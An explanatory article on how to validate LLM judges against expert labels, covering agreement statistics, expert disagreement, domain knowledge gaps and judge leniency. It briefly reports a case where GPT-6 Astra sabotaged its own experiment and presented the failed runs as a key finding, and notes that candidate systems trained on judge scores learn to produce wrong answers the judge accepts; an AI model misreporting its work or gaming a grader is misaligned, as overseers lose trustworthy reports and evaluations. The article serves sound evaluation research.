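# Validating LLM judges in unfamiliar domains, against adversarial text and across model versions

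## What an LLM judge is and what validating one means

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that reads and produces text. An LLM judge is an LLM, with a given prompt and settings, that grades the outputs of other AI systems in place of a human expert. Researchers and companies use LLM judges to compare chatbots, provide feedback while training new models, and label data.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chatbots on requests with no single right answer, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. Older automatic measures count the words an output shares with a reference text, so they work badly when many different texts would be acceptable. Human graders can assess such outputs, but they are slow and expensive. As a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed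 with human preferences in over 80% of comparisons, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Human evaluation appeared in 43% of the 2025 papers, and only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked a judge against human judgments.

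### How a judge reaches a verdict

The judge's prompt describes the task, sets out a rubric, and supplies the original question and the candidate text, which is the output to be graded. The system that wrote the candidate text is called the candidate system. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators, defines a rubric as a grading framework that domain experts help develop, with explicit criteria for each scoring level. Some prompts also include a reference answer.

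The model then writes a response, and a short program extracts the verdict from it. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number from 1 to 10. Other judges answer yes or no to each item on a checklist. An evaluator can also compute a score without a written response. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) averaged the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Changing the prompt, the settings or the model can change the verdicts, so each fixed combination of the three counts as one judge version.

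In single-output grading, the judge is given one candidate text and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict. In pairwise comparison, it is given two and picks the better one. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences that absolute scores miss, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and twenty candidate systems make 190 pairs. The verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Their remedy was to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only when the same answer won both times.

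A reference answer helps most when the judge might not work out the right answer on its own. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing the answers to each in both orders. GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so these figures are out of date. The errors are still instructive, though, because GPT-4 could solve at least one of the misjudged problems when asked separately, but was misled by the wrong answers in front of it.

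### Why experts remain the standard

A judge can grade thousands of outputs for little money and attach an explanation to each. Experts remain the standard all the same, and the reason isn't that they never err. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, define the accuracy of a candidate system as the share of its outputs that humans would mark correct. On that definition the judge's scores are an estimate, and the expert's verdict is the quantity they estimate. The name for that verdict is the reference label. (Experts also disagree with one another; Lee and colleagues assume that some agreed procedure has already settled such cases.)

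Validating a judge means comparing its verdicts with reference labels. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the usual workflow from the literature: evaluators choose the cases and criteria, try out models and prompts, settle on one version, score everything with it and report how closely its scores track a reference. Many evaluators skip the last step. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed research on measuring the uncertainty of language models and found 61 papers that relied on an automated grader, 14 of which had checked it against human judgement.

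### An example with 200 answers

Suppose experts label 200 answers from one candidate system, marking 160 correct and 40 incorrect. The judge grades the same answers without seeing the labels. Outputs with both a reference label and a judge verdict form a calibration set, which evaluators use to estimate the judge's errors.

| | Experts: correct | Experts: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 152 | 16 | 168 |
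| Judge rejects | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The judge and the experts agree on 152 + 24 = 176 answers, or 88%. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would agree with the experts on 160, or 80%, only 8 percentage points less.

Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. In the notation of *Judge's Verdict* (2025),

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

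where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The experts mark 80% of the answers correct and the judge accepts 84%. Two graders who handed out verdicts at random at those rates would agree with probability 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.704. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), about 0.59. For the judge that accepts everything it is 0. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a practical guide from Google, treats 0.61 as the threshold for "substantial" agreement, so this judge falls just short. Among the human graders in *Judge's Verdict*, the average kappa was 0.801.

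Kappa is still one number for two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct outputs that the judge accepts, here 152/160 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of truly incorrect outputs that it rejects, here 24/40 = 0.60. This judge rarely turns away a good answer, and it passes four bad ones in ten. Anyone who wants a judge to keep wrong answers away from users should care far more about the 0.60 than about the 88%. (Terminology varies: Chrome for Developers treat a failure as the event to detect, so their "recall" is the specificity defined here.)

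Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which here gives 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55. It equals the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers, 95%, minus its acceptance rate for incorrect ones, 40%. A perfect judge has a J of 1, while one that accepts everything or tosses a coin has a J of 0, because its verdicts don't depend on whether the answer is correct.

LLM judges do make lopsided errors of this kind in practice. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, check short science answers against ten-item checklists. It erred on 4.72% of its verdicts, nearly always by crediting an item that was absent from the answer. It credited 10.4% of absent items and missed only 0.1% of those present.

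These figures come from a sample of 200 answers, and another sample would have given slightly different ones. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated so that about 95 of 100 repeated samples would give a range containing the true value. Wilson's method, a standard one, gives an interval of about 83% to 92% for the 88% agreement. The interval for sensitivity, which is estimated from 160 correct answers, is about 0.90 to 0.97. Specificity is estimated from only 40 incorrect answers, so its interval is much wider, from about 0.45 to 0.74. This calibration set is therefore too small to show whether the judge catches fewer than half of the wrong answers or close to three-quarters.

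The judge also accepts 84% of the answers when only 80% are correct, so its raw acceptance rate overstates the candidate system's accuracy. Evaluators can correct this bias if they know the judge's error rates.

### Reliability and validity

An LLM judge is reliable if it gives the same output the same verdict each time it runs, and valid if its verdicts are correct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

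Reliability is much the easier of the two to measure because it requires no labels. An evaluator runs the judge several times on the same inputs and checks whether its verdicts change. This test is sensible, but a judge that accepts every input would also pass it, since its verdicts never change.

Running the same judge repeatedly doesn't remove systematic error either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested majority votes among repeated runs of one judge. On LLMBar, a deliberately tricky set of pairwise comparisons, the smallest model tested was right 46.3% of the time with a single run and 48.2% with five votes. Voting helped little because the runs mostly made the same mistakes.

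Agreement between different judges can mislead in the same way. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three LLM judges rated how comprehensive a legal analysis was. They agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 0 is chance-level agreement), but their scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). Some of that weakness must come from noise in the human average, since the annotators barely agreed. Even so, the judges' agreement with each other can't be treated as evidence that they match expert opinion.

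Measuring a judge's accuracy requires labels. Some statistics from educational testing can be computed without them, including KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. Zhu computed a KR-20 of 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on verdicts with no errors. Because the judge scored almost the same as a flawless grader would have, KR-20 can't be a measure of its accuracy.

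### The inference and its five premises

Evaluators validate a judge in order to use it on outputs that no expert will read. The reasoning runs: it agreed with experts on the sample, so its scores can be trusted on new outputs. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is a careful instance. Five experts labelled a sample, the judges' kappas against them (0.77 to 0.84) fell within the range that the experts reached with one another, and the paper concludes that this "supports using the judges to score the benchmark at scale". The step from sample to scale needs five premises:

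1. The labels express the right standard.
2. The sample is large enough.
3. The new outputs resemble the labelled ones.
4. Nobody, and no training process, has selected the new outputs to exploit the judge's errors.
5. The judge has not changed.

The sections that follow examine these premises. Each can fail while the agreement figure stays exactly as it was.

Whether the labels express the right standard depends on who supplied them. Narayanan compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.55 with the three experts' ratings and about 0.04 with the five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers agreed well among themselves, so they weren't answering at random, and the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's scores did. This single dataset doesn't show which panel was right, but an evaluator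 who had only the crowdworkers' labels would have rejected a judge that the experts' labels supported.

A validation sample needs enough examples of the rarer class, as the 40 incorrect answers showed. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for appeal-court judgments, supports its use of an LLM judge with 50 cases that four legal experts reviewed. Chrome for Developers suggests a final test on 15 to 20 fresh samples; if a fifth of those are wrong, specificity is calculated from only three or four answers. The samples also have to be fresh, because an evaluator who has adjusted the prompt until the judge agrees with a set of labels can't use that set to show how well the judge will do elsewhere.

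Distribution shift is a difference between the outputs a judge was checked on and those it now grades. It can lower agreement with experts even when the judge behaves exactly as before. Suppose the judge from the example, with its sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.60, grades answers from a weaker candidate system that is right only 40% of the time. Agreement with experts falls from 88% to 74%, and kappa from 0.59 to 0.50, only because there are more wrong answers for the judge to accept by mistake. In a more serious case, such as a subject the judge knows less well, sensitivity and specificity would change too.

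Filtering answers with a judge makes the judge worse at finding errors in those that remain, even when no one intends harm. Suppose a developer runs the 200 answers through the judge and keeps the 168 that it accepts. The judge has rated all 168 as correct, but only 152 of them are, or about 90%. Because the judge has already accepted the 16 wrong answers, a second pass would catch none of them, so its specificity on the filtered set is zero. Training a candidate system to raise its score from the judge can make the problem worse by teaching the system to produce more of the kinds of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

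A newer or larger model is not a safe substitute for the judge that passed the check. When Yang, Hou and Yang replaced a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with a 32-billion-parameter one, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on LLMBar but fell from 78% to 77% on another set of comparisons. The judge can also change without the evaluator intending it. NAAIMES warns that a provider may serve the same model in a degraded state, for instance at lower numerical precision, and that evaluators may struggle to notice this from overall scores.

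More labels from the same pool would narrow the confidence intervals, but they would give no information about how the judge performs on a new subject, on text optimised against it, or with a later version of the model.

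## What to compare the judge with when experts disagree

Checking a judge against reference labels assumes that each output has one right verdict and that the label records it. But experts often give different verdicts on the same output, and evaluators usually keep only the majority verdict as the label. Whether that does any harm depends on why the experts differed.

Some disagreements come from mistakes, such as when an expert overlooks a wrong dose that they would catch on a second look. A majority vote works well here, because several experts are unlikely to make the same mistake. Other disagreements come from a vague rubric. Two careful experts who must say whether an answer is "helpful" may interpret the word differently. Adding more experts only shows which interpretation is more popular, so the evaluator has to rewrite the rubric.

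Some outputs also have more than one defensible rating, even when the raters are careful. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of users' messages to medical chatbots and had raters mark whether the replies showed suitable caution. One message broke off at "Is doing only 1 line of coke s". Gemini 3.5 Flash said the question seemed cut off, guessed the rest, and firmly answered no. Under the rubric, replies pass if they acknowledge missing information and fail if they answer confidently as if nothing were missing. This reply did some of both. An LLM judge failed it, but Afrasyab notes that a clinician might reasonably have passed it.

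Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy, meaning that a rater may consider several ratings of the same item reasonable. Their definition also covers some vague rubrics. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, distinguishes two sources of indeterminacy. A task is ambiguous if the instruction gives too little context to infer what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". An evaluator can often fix vagueness with a better definition, but no rubric can supply context missing from a user's message.

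### How forced choice can pick the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues break the validation of a judge into three steps, each of which involves a choice.

1. **Elicitation.** Raters either pick one option (forced choice) or mark every option they consider reasonable (a response set).
2. **Aggregation.** The evaluator combines the ratings of each item, either into a single label or into a list showing how often raters chose each option.
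3. **Comparison.** The evaluator applies the same procedure to the judge and measures how far its ratings are from the experts'.

The usual practice is to have each rater choose one option, take the majority choice as the label, and measure agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. But a forced choice doesn't record whether the rater also found the other option reasonable.

Suppose an evaluator wants a judge to block unsafe medical answers, and tests two judges on 100 medical answers. The experts consider 60 answers clearly safe and 20 clearly unsafe. They could defend either rating for the remaining 20, but rate them safe when forced to choose.

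| Answers | Experts: reasonable ratings | Experts: forced choice | Judge A: reasonable ratings | Judge A: forced choice | Judge B: both formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 15 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 5 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 20 | safe or unsafe | safe | safe or unsafe | unsafe | safe |

On forced choices, judge A agrees with the experts on 80 answers and judge B on 95, so the evaluator picks B. But if the service wants to block every answer that an expert could reasonably call unsafe, A is the better judge, because it blocks all 40 of those answers and B blocks only 15.

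Comparing response sets would have given the right ranking. For each answer, write down the probability that a rater includes "safe" and the probability that a rater includes "unsafe". A clearly safe answer has the pair (1, 0) and a borderline one has (1, 1). With $Y^J$ for the judge's pair and $Y^H$ for the experts', the measure that Guerdan and colleagues recommend is the mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert Y^J - Y^H \rVert^2\right].$$

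Judge A's error is 0. Judge B is off by 1 on each of the 20 borderline answers and by 2 on each of the 5 unsafe answers it passed, so its error is (20 + 10)/100 = 0.30.

A more permissive service might want to block only the 20 answers that are definitely unsafe. Judge A's forced choices would then block 20 too many, and B would do better in that format. A's response sets would still get all 100 decisions right, since they distinguish the borderline answers from the clear ones. The choice between the two policies belongs to whoever runs the service, but using a majority label can settle it without anyone noticing.

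How much this matters depends on how often raters choose one rating when they also consider another reasonable. In the example, the experts chose "safe" 80 times, and on 20 of those they also considered "unsafe" reasonable, a share of 0.25. Guerdan and colleagues estimated this share for LLM judges by having them rate every item ten times in each format. For ratings of the fluency of summaries, the share ranged from 0.1 for one judge to 0.53 for another. Judges that mark the same options as reasonable can therefore give quite different forced choices.

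Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. On the fluency task, selecting by one forced-choice measure led to GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates. That choice increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points. But on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, selecting by kappa led to the best judge.

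The existing datasets contained only forced choices from humans, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets, trying out shares within the range they had found among the judges. The 31% is a worst case under those assumptions, and the models are several generations old, but the logic of the example doesn't depend on either.

The remedies take fairly little work. An evaluator can add a well-defined "maybe" or "tie" option for raters who find two ratings reasonable. If forced-choice labels already exist, experts can re-rate a small subset both by choosing one option and by marking every reasonable option. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. However, marking every reasonable option may take raters longer, and the method doesn't cover continuous scales such as 1 to 100.

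### Expert agreement as a benchmark

Many evaluators handle disagreement more simply, by measuring how often experts agree with one another and using that rate as the target for the judge. If experts agree only 60% of the time, it seems unfair to demand 90% from a judge. On this argument, a judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree among themselves can replace one of them. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, and current judges often meet the target on much harder material.

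*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss et al., 2026) used a GPT-5.5 judge to compare research reports written by an automated pipeline. It checked the judge against 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, five for each of 10 pairs of reports. The judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgments, while two experts agreed with each other on 58%. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas on six dimensions. The average correlation between experts was 0.57. The correlation with the experts' scores was 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.43 for the weakest judge tested.

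There is a sound argument behind the benchmark, provided everyone's mistakes are random. Suppose each expert gives the wrong verdict on a share $e$ of outputs, the judge gives the wrong verdict on a share $d$, and none of these errors are related. With two possible verdicts, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. The judge and an expert agree with probability $(1-d)(1-e) + de$. The difference between the second figure and the first is

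$$(e - d)(1 - 2e).$$

If experts are right more than half the time, this is zero exactly when $d = e$ and positive exactly when the judge is more accurate than the experts. Under these conditions, a judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is as accurate as they are.

However, when experts often disagree, their agreement rate is a low target for the judge. Choosing between two reports at random would produce 50% agreement, so the experts in Artiles and colleagues' check, at 58%, were only 8 points above chance. The 95% interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%.

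A judge can also beat the target without being better than an expert. If the five experts split four to one on every pair of reports, two experts picked at random would agree 60% of the time. A judge that always sided with the majority would agree with a randomly picked expert 80% of the time. It would score higher because it avoids individual experts' quirks, but it would still share any error that most of them made.

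The independence assumption matters most. For example, if 80 of 100 answers are correct and two experts each give the wrong verdict on a random 10%, the experts would agree on 82% of answers. A judge that also gives 10 wrong verdicts, all by accepting incorrect answers, would agree with each expert on 82% too. But it would accept half of the incorrect answers (specificity 0.50), while an expert would accept a tenth (specificity 0.90).

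Correlations miss a different kind of one-sided error. A judge that gave every idea one point too many would have the same correlation with the experts as one that gave the right scores. Average scores do vary between judges. For ideas from Liu and colleagues' best system, GPT-6 Astra gave an average of 4.18 out of 5 for importance and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 3.26. This difference may not matter to someone ranking systems, but it should matter to anyone deciding whether the ideas are good enough to pursue.

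### Four judges and two clinicians

Most of this happened in Afrasyab's medical study. Two independent clinicians, identified only as O and G, marked 50 of the chatbots' replies as suitably cautious or overconfident, without knowing which model wrote them or what the LLM judges had decided. Four LLM judges marked the same replies. O marked 26 replies as suitably cautious, and G marked 35.

In the table, "lenient" counts the replies that the judge accepted and the clinician rejected, and "strict" counts the reverse. The last row treats G as a judge.

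| | Agreement with O | Lenient / strict against O | Agreement with G | Lenient / strict against G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 17 / 1 | 78% | 9 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64% | 16 / 2 | 78% | 8 / 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78% | 9 / 2 | 76% | 5 / 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12 / 2 | 70% | 8 / 7 |
| Clinician G | 74% | 11 / 2 | | |

Grok passes the benchmark, agreeing with O on 78% of replies and with G on 76%, while the clinicians agree with each other on 74%. Kappa is also higher between Grok and O (0.55) than between the clinicians (0.47). But Grok is more lenient than O in 9 of their 11 disagreements. If O's standard is right, Grok misses 9 of the 24 overconfident replies.

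G disagrees with O in almost the same pattern as Grok does, accepting 11 of the 24 replies that O rejected. Grok is lenient compared with O but slightly strict compared with G. Afrasyab suggests that the clinicians may hold two defensible philosophies. One is to ask for clarification before advising, and the other is to give conditional safety advice and acknowledge the uncertainty. If so, whether Grok is too lenient depends on which philosophy the chatbot's operator wants, and more labels from the same two clinicians wouldn't settle it.

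GPT-5.5 is a clearer case because it is more lenient than both clinicians. It was more lenient than O on 17 replies and stricter on 1, and more lenient than G on 9 and stricter on 2, so neither clinician's standard accounts for its verdicts. Yet it agrees with G on 78% of replies, more often than O agrees with G. An evaluator who had hired only G and looked only at raw agreement would have been reassured, despite the judge's leniency.

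The study also shows that a majority label can depend arbitrarily on the choice of third rater. Afrasyab, a physician, was the third rater and agreed with O on 47 of the 50 replies, so the majority verdict was close to O's. GPT-5.5 made 16 lenient errors and 1 strict error against that majority, Opus made 16 and 3, Gemini 12 and 3, and Grok 10 and 4. A third rater with G's outlook would have produced a more lenient reference, and the same judges would have looked better.

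The sample is small, with 50 replies to 33 distinct prompts, and the intervals are wide, from 0.30 to 0.77 for Grok's kappa with O and from 0.24 to 0.68 for the clinicians' with each other. All four judges were significantly more lenient than O, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than G. Automatically cutting messages in half also produced some odd test cases, and in Afrasyab's own audit 14 of the 33 prompts could still be answered as they stood. These flaws don't seem to explain the leniency. On the 28 replies to clinical questions that did lack information, the judges' average acceptance rate was 29 percentage points above the majority's, compared with 21 on the full set.

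### What a replacement test decides

Comparing two agreement figures by eye ignores sampling error, which a formal test can account for. The best-known test for LLM judges is the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025. It needs at least three human annotators who have labelled the same outputs.

The procedure leaves out one annotator at a time. For each output, the evaluator counts how many of the remaining annotators agree with the judge and how many agree with the annotator who was left out. Whichever of the two has more agreement wins that output, and a tie counts as a win for both. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of outputs that the judge wins against annotator $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share that the annotator wins. The evaluator then tests the null hypothesis

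$$H_0: \rho^f_j \le \rho^h_j - \varepsilon.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is than the annotator, and the suggested value for experts is 0.2. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the judge is at most slightly worse than annotator $j$ at matching the rest of the panel. The judge passes if the null hypothesis is rejected for at least half of the annotators.

Passing the test supports a fairly narrow decision, which is to let the judge replace a typical member of this panel on outputs like these. The test is a better basis for that decision than comparing two percentages, because it accounts for chance and requires the evaluator to state a tolerance in advance. But it counts agreement, so it too can miss one-sided errors. The judge in the earlier example, which accepted half of the incorrect answers, would be expected to win exactly as often as the experts.

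With three of those experts, a tolerance of 0.2 and about a hundred answers, even a judge that accepted every answer would be expected to pass the basic version of the test. It would win on about 85% of the answers, compared with 93% for the expert, and that 8-point gap is well within the tolerance. To guard against this, an evaluator can also report sensitivity and specificity against each expert separately, and set a minimum for whichever of the two measures reflects the more harmful kind of error.

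### Checking each criterion separately

Experts may agree closely about one quality of an answer and hardly at all about another, and the same goes for judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges on clinical or healthcare tasks. When studies compared the judge with human experts, alignment was often moderate to strong but varied substantially by task. The studies also used different measures of alignment, including percentage agreement, kappa and correlation, which can't be compared directly. A general finding that judges do well in healthcare is therefore weak evidence about any particular judge, and even weaker evidence about one item on its rubric.

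In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra passed overall and matched the experts' level of agreement on every dimension except soundness, meaning whether an idea's core argument holds together. The experts also agreed least on soundness. In a separate experiment, an AI agent expanded short idea summaries into detailed research plans, keeping the core idea fixed. For the best system's ideas, the average soundness score from two judges rose from 3.79 to 4.08, while importance fell slightly. Some of the rise may be deserved, since a fuller plan can fill real gaps in an argument. Still, comparing a terse system with a wordy one on soundness would partly measure length, and the average correlation of 0.59 does not reveal this problem.

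In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to write second opinions on 300 difficult published medical cases. Physicians rated 110 of the cases, and the team used those ratings to calibrate its judge separately on each criterion, such as factual grounding, differential diagnosis, management and safety, before using it on the other 190. Structured reports scored higher overall than free-form ones for seven of the eight models, with the clearest advantage in management (2.740 against 2.436). That management advantage depends on how well the judge scores management plans, and close agreement with physicians about the diagnosis would not support it.

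## How judges go wrong in subjects they do not know

A judge that does well on every criterion in one subject may still lack the knowledge to grade another. A domain is unfamiliar to a judge if the judge lacks something it needs to tell good answers from bad ones, even if the domain is ordinary to an expert.

A judge may not know a fact it needs. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes a question, written by finance professionals, about a company that leases telephones for two years. The company pays $3,000 in April 2023, $9,000 in March 2024 and $9,000 in March 2025. The accounting rule for such leases spreads the total evenly over the two years, which gives an expense of $7,875 for 2023. A judge that didn't know the rule could easily accept $3,000, the amount the company paid that year.

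Cultural norms are harder to look up than facts because people rarely write them down. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in AI-written text, describes a story set in Bangladesh in which a character visits a coffee shop, although local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story, set in Indonesia, presents the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Neither detail is a factual error that a judge could look up. Judges also have trouble in languages with little training data, where they often defaulted to middling scores on MM-Eval, an earlier benchmark that *JuICE* cites.

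Some work is beyond the judge's ability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' responses so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge with the same weakness would probably accept that report.

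When a judge lacks knowledge of a subject, its errors are hard to notice. A technical fault usually leaves a trace, such as a missing score, but this judge still returns a verdict in the right format, with a fluent explanation. If it doesn't know the fact or norm that makes an answer wrong, it has no reason to reject the answer, and its approval looks just like a well-founded one. A false belief does more damage, because it can lead the judge to reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones.

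### Can a judge grade what it cannot solve?

Many people doubt that a judge can grade an answer to a question it couldn't answer itself. The argument has three premises:

1. To recognise a correct answer, a judge must know it already or be able to work it out.
2. A judge that gets the question wrong when asked directly can do neither.
3. Nothing in the judge's prompt makes up for the gap.

Whether a judge needs to know the answer depends on the task. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors together. A judge can also spot a contradiction or an arithmetic mistake without knowing the right result. But to check a bare fact, such as the deadline for an appeal, the judge has to know it or look it up. Unfamiliar domains are full of such facts and norms, so checking an answer in them is often no easier than producing one.

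Krumdick and colleagues measured how closely a model's ability to grade answers to a question is related to its ability to answer the question itself. Six models answered 160 business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and three expert annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then served as judges. The team split each judge's results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, as Cohen's kappa.

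| Task | GPT-4o's own answer | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the correct answer of two | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pick the correct answer of two | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Mark one answer | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Mark one answer | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it had got wrong, though its kappa of 0.30 was better than chance. Phi-4, a smaller model, was at chance level (−0.08) on the same task. The second premise is therefore slightly overstated, but these results give evaluators little reassurance.

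Judges can also grade badly on questions they can answer. GPT-4o scored only 0.46 when marking single answers to questions it had answered correctly, and GPT-4 had earlier accepted wrong solutions to a problem it could solve. Giving the judge the domain's questions is therefore an easy first test, but only a poor score is informative about how well it will grade.

On the questions that GPT-4o got wrong, the judge mostly lacked knowledge. It went from 0.30 to 0.83 on the same answers when it was given an expert-written reference (last column), which counts against the explanation that these answers are hard for anyone to grade. The third premise therefore fails whenever the prompt contains a correct reference.

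These models date from 2024, and current ones would get fewer of the questions wrong, but they would still have difficulty with harder questions and more specialised fields. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When an LLM graded the exam, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. This fits the pattern, although a single exam can't show that missing legal knowledge caused the difference.

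### When references help and when judges override them

A correct reference can matter more than the choice of judge. On pairs of answers to questions the judge itself had got wrong, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 when given an expert-written reference, about twice what GPT-4o reached without one.

An expert doesn't have to write the reference answer, as long as someone checks it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with references written by experts and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after experts had confirmed them. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that the team had deliberately made wrong, so a wrong reference was worse than none.

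Unchecked references do contain errors. The team reviewed the 40 GPT-4-written references for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found faults in 15. Checking takes expert time, but one reference serves every candidate system that answers the question. This makes references a good investment for a fixed benchmark. They are of little use for live questions from users, which nobody has answered in advance. (A judge with web search can sometimes find the missing facts for itself.)

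The judge also has to follow the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might name either another goalkeeper (Jens Lehmann) or someone unconnected with football. The judge's instructions were to grade by the reference it was given, so it should have accepted answers that matched the new name and rejected "Buffon".

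Many of the 13 judges failed to grade by the reference when it was false. On science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance. The judges often rejected answers that plainly matched the reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points on every dataset. Model size didn't reliably help, but training a model to reason did: Qwen3-30B lost 49 points on the science questions, while its reasoning version lost 14.

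Several results point to the judges' own beliefs as the cause:

- When the false reference matched what the judge already believed, the drop nearly vanished.
- The drop was larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one.
- It was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, about which a judge is likely to be less sure.

Prompting GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its drop on the science questions from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66, although the same prompt helped when the false references were plausible.

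If these results carry over, a judge with no knowledge of a subject will usually follow a correct reference. The risk is greater when the judge has partial knowledge and may be confident in a wrong answer, for example about a court with an unusual deadline or a medical guideline that has reversed long-standing advice.

Judges are sometimes right to override a reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges notice that a reference was wrong and still grade the answer correctly. Since real references contain errors, an evaluator could tell the judge to grade strictly by the reference and record any objection separately for an expert to review.

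A sufficiently specific rubric can also supply knowledge the judge lacks. The criterion "the expense is spread evenly over the lease" states the accounting rule, whereas a judge must already know the rule to apply "the accounting treatment is correct". In the *JuICE* experiments, judges caught more of the subtle cultural errors when their prompt included a list of error types with examples.

### Leniency towards wrong answers

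The clearest evidence that judges accept too much comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study of feedback on student programs. In the study, 14 language models wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, to help the students fix them. The same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Experts had labelled the comments from six of the models, roughly 6,000 in all.

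Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, although they should have been able to check each comment against the code and the assignment. Evidently, a judge can check answers badly even when it has the material to check them against.

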